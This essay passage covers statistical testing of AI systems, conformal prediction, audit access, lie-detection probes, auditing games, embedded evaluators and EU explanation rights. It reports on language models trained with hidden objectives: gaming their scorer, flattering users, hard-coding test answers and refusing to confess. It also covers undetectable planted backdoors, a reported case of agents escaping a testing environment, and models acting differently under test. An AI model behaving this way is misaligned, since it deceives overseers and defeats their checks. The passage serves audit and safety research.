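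Computational reliabilism also gives limited help when a doctor and a model disagree. It suggests following whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that hospitals already use models in cases where nobody knows which is more reliable. A refused loan applicant has a similar problem. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), reliability concerns a model's overall record, not the individual decision, and an ordinary applicant can't be expected to evaluate that record. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) raises another objection, that features inside an artefact are indispensable to its reliability.

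### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the cases it meets, and an auditor draws n cases independently from the same population. The chance that the auditor sees no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance would be below 5 per cent for a certain p, a test without failures rules out that p with 95 per cent confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

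| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the first three of these numbers, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the last. The formula does not depend on the model's design, so it applies equally to a scorecard, a neural network and a human clerk.

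A test that allows no failures can reject systems that meet the required limit. If the limit is 0.1 per cent, a system that fails in 0.05 per cent of cases has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a failure. An auditor can allow for some failures by testing more cases. Establishing the same limit takes about 4,700 cases if one failure is allowed and about 7,800 if three are. The auditor must choose the number of cases beforehand, because anyone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually pass some bad systems. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) therefore proposes that regulators publish the acceptable failure rate and the range of input variations before the test. The required number of cases follows from the failure rate and the confidence level, and a system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate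 is within the limit.

Many current tests are too small to support the conclusions people might draw from them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight sets of prompts that testers use to check language models for harmful outputs. One set has 313 prompts, and a model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1 per cent chance of producing none on it. The largest set has 2,100 prompts, so a test with no harmful outputs rules out only rates above 0.14 per cent. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to rule out a rate of 1 per cent.

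Direct testing can't show that the most critical software is as reliable as it needs to be. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of failure-free operation, or more than 340,000 years on a single machine. Littlewood and Strigini warned in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that such requirements often lie near or beyond the state of the art. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports their conclusion that nobody can confirm that software has reached such levels. This was already true of software that programmers wrote line by line, so the problem isn't specific to machine learning.

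Proofs can reduce the amount of testing needed. If a developer proves that a program is correct except on a region that contains a share w of its cases, the overall failure rate is w times the failure rate inside that region. If the target is one in a billion and w is one in a thousand, the rate inside the region need only be below one in a million. Showing this takes about 3 million test cases from the region instead of 3 billion from all cases. Certificates for neural networks could help in the same way, if the developer separately establishes that the original outputs are correct.

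A second safeguard may help less than people expect because it can miss the same cases as the model, just as two lenders that use the same model can make the same errors. If a model and a doctor each miss one tumour in 100, and nobody knows how their errors overlap, *R-BED* supports only the conclusion that both miss between zero and one in 100.

### When the bound lapses

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent. If an auditor tests 3,000 images from 100 patients, and the model gets either all or none of each patient's images right, the test provides only as much evidence as 100 independent cases. A perfect result then rules out failure rates above about 3 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent.

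It also assumes that the test cases and later cases come from the same population. Suppose a driving system fails in 0.1 per cent of daytime cases and 0.9 per cent of night-time ones. A test with equal numbers of each would show a failure rate of about 0.5 per cent, but if nine tenths of the cases in use are daytime ones, the true rate is 0.18 per cent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes correcting for this by sorting the test cases into classes and re-weighting the results to match how often each class is expected to occur in use.

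Re-weighting can't make up for having too few cases of one kind. If only 30 of an auditor's 3,000 patients were children, a test with no failures would rule out failure rates above 0.1 per cent for the whole population, but only those above 9.5 per cent for children. A clinic that treats only children must use the larger figure. Re-weighting also requires the failure rate within each class to stay the same. In the two-hospital example, the scanner rule does badly at the second hospital because the relation between scanner and illness is different there, so re-weighting the first hospital's results by scanner type would not predict the poor performance.

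Besides changing the proportions of the classes, an attacker can search for an input that makes the filter fail and then reuse it. If a filter fails on one input in 1,000, someone who keeps submitting ordinary inputs has a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure within 2,995 attempts, by the same formula that gives the size of the test. The attacker can then submit that input repeatedly, and the filter will fail every time. A test on randomly drawn cases therefore bounds the rate of accidental failures, but the threat from an attacker needs a separate assessment.

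### Conformal prediction

A failure rate describes a model's answers as a group. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, instead gives a set of possible labels for each case. If a hospital chooses 90 per cent coverage, the set will include the correct diagnosis for at least 90 per cent of patients on average. The method works with any model that scores each label.

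1. The hospital sets aside 999 patients with known diagnoses whom the developer did not use in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each of them, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model considered the truth unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold, because 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900. Suppose this score is 0.85.
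4. For a new patient, it computes the same kind of score for every possible diagnosis and keeps those with a score of 0.85 or less, which are the ones the model considers at least 15 per cent likely.

If the model gives a new patient a 70 per cent chance of pneumonia, a 20 per cent chance of heart failure and a 10 per cent chance of being healthy, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. The set might contain a single diagnosis for an easy case and several for a confusing one.

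The proof assumes only that the 999 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Random sampling from one population satisfies this. If there are no ties, the new patient's score for the correct diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. The set misses the correct diagnosis only if that rank is above 900, and the probability of this is 100/1,000, or 10 per cent. Coverage averages 90 per cent over many calibration samples, and for any one sample it usually lies between about 88 and 92 per cent.

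Using the method doesn't require knowing how the model works or whether it is accurate. If the model is poor, the sets will contain many labels, so the doctor can see the problem from their size. But a model that relies on a spurious feature can produce small sets. If the method were applied to the scanner rule with a target of 85 per cent, it could give every patient a single diagnosis and meet the target at the first hospital but miss it at the second, because the patients at the two hospitals are not exchangeable.

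Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over patients. A method can average 90 per cent coverage with 100 per cent for nine tenths of the population and 0 per cent for the remaining tenth. If that tenth consists of people with a certain illness, the method could miss the illness every time and still meet the guarantee.

A hospital would prefer 90 per cent coverage for each individual patient, meaning among all people with exactly the same input. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no method can usefully guarantee this without further assumptions. Suppose the inputs are so detailed that no two patients share one. Everyone with this patient's exact X-ray might have a certain rare disease, but the calibration data would almost certainly look the same either way, because they contain no such X-ray. A method that guarantees 90 per cent coverage in every possible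 population must therefore include the rare disease in this patient's set at least 90 per cent of the time. The same is true of every other diagnosis, so the set would generally be too large to be of use to a doctor.

Asking for 99 per cent coverage overall guarantees at least 90 per cent coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without naming the groups. Even if all the misses fall in a single tenth, that tenth still has 90 per cent coverage. This crude method requires much larger prediction sets, but in 2019 Foygel Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

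Other extensions add information or settle for a different guarantee:

- The hospital can calibrate separately for groups it names in advance, such as men and women, or patients on each type of scanner. Each group then has 90 per cent coverage, but needs enough calibration cases of its own.
- If certain kinds of input become more common, the hospital can give similar calibration cases more weight. It has to know how much more common they are, and the relation between inputs and diagnoses must not have changed.
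- It can also adjust the threshold as it learns the true diagnoses, asking for larger sets after a miss and smaller ones after a success. Gibbs and Candès showed in 2021 that this brings the long-run coverage to the target however the population changes. The hospital has to learn the diagnoses promptly, and the patients it sees just after a change may still have poor coverage.

With separate calibration, the hospital again has to know which groups matter, and it needs a record of who belongs to them.

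### Outputs that people can check one at a time

These statistics are unnecessary when somebody can check the output itself. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm the answer, 83 and 97, by multiplying them. The check works the same way whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess.

A machine-checked proof works the same way. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a permitted rule. AI systems produced many such proofs in 2026. The systems are opaque, and some of the patterns that led them to a proof may have been irrelevant, but that is no reason to doubt a proof that passes the check. People still have to read the formal statement of the theorem, which is usually far shorter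 than the proof, to make sure it expresses what they wanted to prove.

With a perfect check, an unreliable system wastes effort but causes no errors. If it is right once in 100 attempts, its user needs about 100 attempts to get a correct answer and never accepts a wrong one. With an imperfect check, the share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how reliable the system is. Suppose a set of software tests passes every correct program and one in every 1,000 faulty ones. If the system that writes the programs is right 1 per cent of the time, about 9 per cent of the programs that pass are faulty. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, only about 0.01 per cent are.

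Some practical decisions come close to the mathematical case. A railway can check that a proposed timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once, whatever program drew it up. A benefits office can recalculate a payment from the rules. If a model flags a card payment as fraud, the bank can ask the customer, though this doesn't catch the frauds the model missed.

A model's diagnoses can be only partly checked. A biopsy can confirm or refute a suspected tumour, but doctors don't biopsy everyone the model calls healthy, and those patients may learn of a mistake only when they become ill. Checking earlier would often require the expertise or procedure that the model was meant to replace.

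Credit and parole decisions are much further from the mathematical case, because they depend on predictions about what a person will do. A lender can check whether an applicant missed three payments, but not whether she will repay the next loan. If it refuses her, it never finds out. Similarly, a parole board never learns whether a prisoner it keeps in prison would have reoffended if released. Even a known outcome does not show whether the prediction was sound. If a model gives someone a 20 per cent risk of rearrest and the police arrest him, 20 per cent may still have been the right figure. Checking it requires the results for many similar people.

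The lender could fill part of the gap in its records by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, but it could then estimate how often the model refuses people who would have repaid. A parole board could hardly release prisoners at random for the same purpose. Its evidence comes mostly from people earlier boards chose to release, who may differ from those kept in prison in ways nobody recorded.

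## What auditors can find out, and what the law entitles people to know

Unlike the lender, an outside auditor can't approve rejected loan applicants to see whether they repay, and has only the access that the lender grants or the law requires. Until recently, auditors and companies had few measurements of how much access an audit needs.

### The case against black-box audits

An auditor with black-box access has to guess which inputs will reveal a fault, so the findings depend heavily on the choice of tests. Casper and colleagues give this as one of several reasons such access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter,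 and the auditor can't tell what would happen if the filter failed.

White-box access allows stronger tests. The auditor can compute gradients to search for adversarial examples, instead of estimating the gradients from many queries. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activity, which may expose a failure even if nobody can find the input that triggers it. Finally, the auditor can train the model a little further on harmful examples to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

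Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the training data and other records separate from the model. In the two-hospital example, an auditor might have found the fault most quickly by sorting the patient records by scanner. To reduce the risk of leaks, which companies fear, auditors could run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the parameters, or work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites.

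This is a good argument that deeper access makes more tests possible, but it doesn't measure how many more faults auditors find. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the necessary minimum and point out that its outputs are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. Wrong answers to test questions are also easy to recognize, whereas an auditor can misread a model's internal activity. However, the outputs match practice only if the company gives the auditor the same answers it gives its customers.

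### What access, queries and computing power are worth

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access by simulating auditors with neural networks, each trained to carry out one audit task. They varied how many queries each network could make, how large it was (their measure of computing power) and how much of the audited model it could access. At the lowest level, it received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the raw score or probabilities behind the answer, then the internal layers one at a time, starting at the output end.

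| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Queries and computing power |
| Detect that the developer returned the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access |
| Detect that a language model's reply is a lie | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 replies per model | Access to one internal layer |

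In the first task, a larger auditor network reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the network was reasonably large. More access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor needs only those outputs to estimate it.

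Auditors can also use more computation to reduce the number of queries they need. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) fits two stand-in models that both roughly reproduce the answers seen so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the real model on the cases where the stand-ins disagree most. With a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately given a large bias, this method took 144 queries on average to estimate the difference between two groups' AUCs to within 0.02, whereas ordinary sampling from each group took 5,956. With a commercial model that sorted biographies by profession, the numbers were 340 and 1,748. The auditor still needs a collection of cases with known correct answers and known groups.

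In the second task, the auditor tries to detect cheating. For example, an auditor submits an application that a bank's model would refuse, and the bank returns the model's response to a similar application that it would approve. An auditor that saw only the yes or no did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.50, no matter how many queries it made or how large it was. On average, seeing the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08, the last internal layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. More queries therefore could not replace access, and even full access gave an average AUC of only about 0.69. A real auditor might do better by comparing the bank's answers with the letters its customers received, which the experiment leaves out.

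Access and queries were closer substitutes in the third task. An auditor trained on 3,000 labelled replies without access to any internal layer had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for one trained on 100 replies with access to the layer nearest the output. With that layer and 3,000 replies, the AUC was 0.98. Each deeper layer added at most 0.01. Results differed widely between models. From the text alone, the auditor reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where more replies could make up for the missing layers. A regulator who set an access rule after testing Gemma would underestimate what an auditor of Mistral needs.

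The small classifiers limit what the first two tasks can show. Each takes in five numbers and, judging by its layer sizes, has 865 parameters, far fewer than even the 46,601 in the bank's hypothetical credit network. A hundred queries reveal a good deal about a function of five numbers, but very little about a model that takes in whole documents. The auditor's network could be more than 200 times the size of the model it audited, which would be too expensive for a leading language model. It had also learned from over 1,000 similar models for which the researchers knew the right answer, while a real auditor usually has only one model and doesn't know the answer. The third task does use large models, but with benchmark data and a single aim. The finding that access hardly matters for measuring group differences is therefore most believable for small models of tabular data. A better method might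 also get more from the same access than these simulated auditors did.

### Probes, feature dictionaries and auditing games

The network that detected lies is a probe, a small classifier that takes another model's internal activity as its input. Casper and colleagues suggest using probes to check whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If a probe can't tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the claim. This would be better evidence than a batch of even-handed answers. But a probe may fail because it is too weak, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it found.

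Probes can also be too specific to the kind of lie they were trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained theirs on replies from models instructed to deceive. With full access and all the data, the probes' average AUC was 0.99 on such lies and 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, where a model faced with a potentially harmful question picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes did no better than guessing for two of the models. Extra training data usually made them slightly worse on new kinds. This is a serious weakness because auditors most want to catch kinds of lies that nobody has labelled yet.

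A learned feature dictionary doesn't require the auditor to name the target in advance. A program studies the model's internal activity h on many texts and learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, …, d_m. It also learns to describe each h as a sum of a few of them, by minimising

‖h − (a₁d₁ + … + a_m d_m)‖² + λ(|a₁| + … + |a_m|)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the coefficients a₁, …, a_m at zero. A person or a language model then labels each direction by reading the texts that activate it. If the model stores its features as overlapping directions (the superposition account), a dictionary can partly separate them.

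Samuel Marks and colleagues tested such tools in an auditing game in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and trained it not to admit this. They then asked four teams to find the objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which was limited to ordinary queries, failed. One failed team is weak evidence, and because the winners had both the parameters and the data, it's unclear which made the difference.

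A larger experiment was less favourable to white-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could make ten guesses about each model. With only a chat window, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a helper model write many varied fragments of text for the audited model to continue. Another tool, which forced the model to begin its reply with chosen words, reached 51.6 per cent. Both tools count as black-box, although neither can be used through an ordinary chat window.

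Feature dictionaries gave little benefit overall. They did help with a model that quietly opposed AI regulation. The investigator identified this behavior in 8 of 16 runs with a dictionary and 1 of 16 without, but forcing the start of the model's reply worked in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The dictionary pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator missed the connection and kept asking general questions. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same evidence, so the result doesn't show that the dictionaries lacked useful information.

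How the researchers had trained the audited models mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over the tools, the investigator found the behaviour most often, in 51.3 per cent of runs, in models that had learned it from invented documents describing it. The rate was lowest, at 22.2 per cent, in models that had learned it from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. With those models, no tool improved on the chat window by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than faults that arise during normal training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that succeed with planted behaviours would succeed with natural ones.

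Audits also have a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant behaviour in a classifier that no efficient black-box test can detect. Under such assumptions, they also proved that for certain simple networks built on random features, even an efficient inspection of the parameters can't detect the planted behaviour.

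### Proving which model produced an output

A bank can deceive an auditor by returning the response to a different application, because the auditor has to trust the bank's account of what it ran. Cryptographic proofs of computation can remove the need for this trust. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each output, it then supplies a proof that the committed model computed that output from the given input. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the parameters.

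Such a scheme is possible because checking a calculation can take much less computation than doing it. Suppose somebody claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing the product the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half of the time, so after 20 random lists the chance of missing the error is below one in a million. Neural networks consist largely of matrix products. Practical proof systems combine checks like this with cryptography that hides the matrices, though producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model.

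With such proofs, the bank could no longer substitute another application's response. If its customers received proofs for the same commitment, the bank also couldn't use one model for auditors and another for the public. But a proof shows only that the bank ran the model it committed to. The first hospital could supply a valid proof for every diagnosis based on the scanner, including the wrong ones. A proof also wouldn't reveal errors in the input data.

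### Assessors inside the companies

Proofs also don't show how a company tests and supervises its models before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outsiders who see only the finished model miss much of the danger. A model may do harm while the company is using it internally, the risk depends partly on the company's controls, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

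In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. The researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

Companies have also controlled what evaluators could publish. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account (METR, 2026). Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

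Anthropic changed its terms in October, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It explained that outsiders could examine information too sensitive to publish and report their conclusions. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

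The arrangement soon produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and listed the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers are better off than they would be under a veto, because they know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

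OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, began with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under.

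Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detailed terms. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI get six weeks with a handful of models and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment. It can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

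Critics had expected more, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that talking to staff is valuable because staff can tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The ban on publishing results about internal models seems the more serious restriction, because Apollo's main argument for working inside companies is that harm can occur before release.

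### The right to information about an automated decision

Embedded assessors examine a few leading models for dangerous behaviour. Someone refused a bank loan wants to know about one decision, and in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them some help. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a contract or consent makes such a decision lawful, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

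Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, so it can be unclear who made the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, a bank refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank decided. The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to explain its score and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated it. But if a bank employee seriously weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply.

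In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment classed her as a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The bank that publishes all 46,601 parameters of its credit network therefore does not give the applicant the explanation this standard requires. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

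The ruling also prevents companies from withholding information simply by claiming it is a trade secret. A company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This makes it easier for applicants to learn why they were refused, though some may still receive only a summary. The phrase "actually used" sets a demanding standard, because many post-hoc explanations don't accurately describe what the model computed, and the Court gave no test for identifying those that do.

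### Duties under the AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to the person concerned, while the EU's AI Act mainly puts duties on the companies that build or use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for credit scoring and for screening job applicants. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit category.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances can make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Where relevant, providers must address threats including adversarial examples and poisoned training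 data. The Act therefore covers opacity, spurious correlation and adversarial fragility to some extent, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate or require anyone to understand how the model works.

For most of the listed uses, including credit and hiring, the provider checks its own compliance, so the Act does not guarantee an outside audit. Market surveillance authorities can demand documentation and data, and also source code if it is necessary and other tests have proved insufficient. These powers broadly match the view that auditors should get at least black-box access, and more when the task requires it.

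Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

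These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Duties for the listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates begin on 2 August 2028. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems but depends on that chapter's definitions, so it is unclear whether anyone can usefully rely on it before December 2027.

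The duty to publish accuracy figures could matter a great deal. Under a 2026 model court rule in New York, people who use AI in legal filings should understand each tool's capabilities and limitations and review its output carefully. Williams (2026) objects in *From Process to Evidence* that nobody has the evidence this requires, such as error rates for particular legal tasks, so the courts ask for checklists and training instead. The AI Act requires the company that built a high-risk system to supply such figures, which it is usually best placed to measure.

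### Whether a counterfactual lets a person challenge a decision

The Court's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* resembles what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been 5,000 euros higher". A program finds it by searching for a small change to the application that reverses the decision. Such explanations are easy to produce and understand, and the lender doesn't have to reveal its model.

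In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Alice Huang and Thomas Grote ask whether counterfactual explanations help a person contest a decision. They distinguish this purpose from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, and recourse, which concerns what a person can do to get a better answer next time. To contest a decision, a person needs enough information to demand that the organisation revoke it. A rejected job applicant who learns that another internship would have secured an interview knows what to do next year, but not whether the rejection was a mistake.

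Suppose an applicant scores 0.46 and needs 0.50. A clerk has recorded someone else's missed payment in her file, which lowers her score by 0.10. Another 4,000 euros of income would raise it by 0.04. If the program treats the income change as smaller than removing the missed payment, the bank will tell her that she would have got the loan with 4,000 euros more income. This accurately describes the model but gives her no reason to suspect the error, so she may look for better-paid work instead of asking the bank to correct her file. If the clerk had mistyped her income instead, an explanation that quoted the recorded figure could have revealed the mistake.

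Huang and Grote are therefore pessimistic about single counterfactuals, especially when the fault lies in the data or the computation. If they are right, an explanation like the one the Court suggested could satisfy Article 15 and still leave a person unable to use the Article 22 right to contest a decision.

Their remedy is to let people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The applicant could resubmit her file with a different postcode or without the missed payment, and see whether the answer changes. With this limited black-box access, she would still have to think of the right question, as an auditor does, and seeing the whole file first would help. The limit matters to the lender because unlimited queries would help people copy the model or find false statements that get a loan approved. Ten queries might be enough to show that her postcode changed the decision, but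 someone would have to test many more applications to find out whether the model treats her neighbours the same way.
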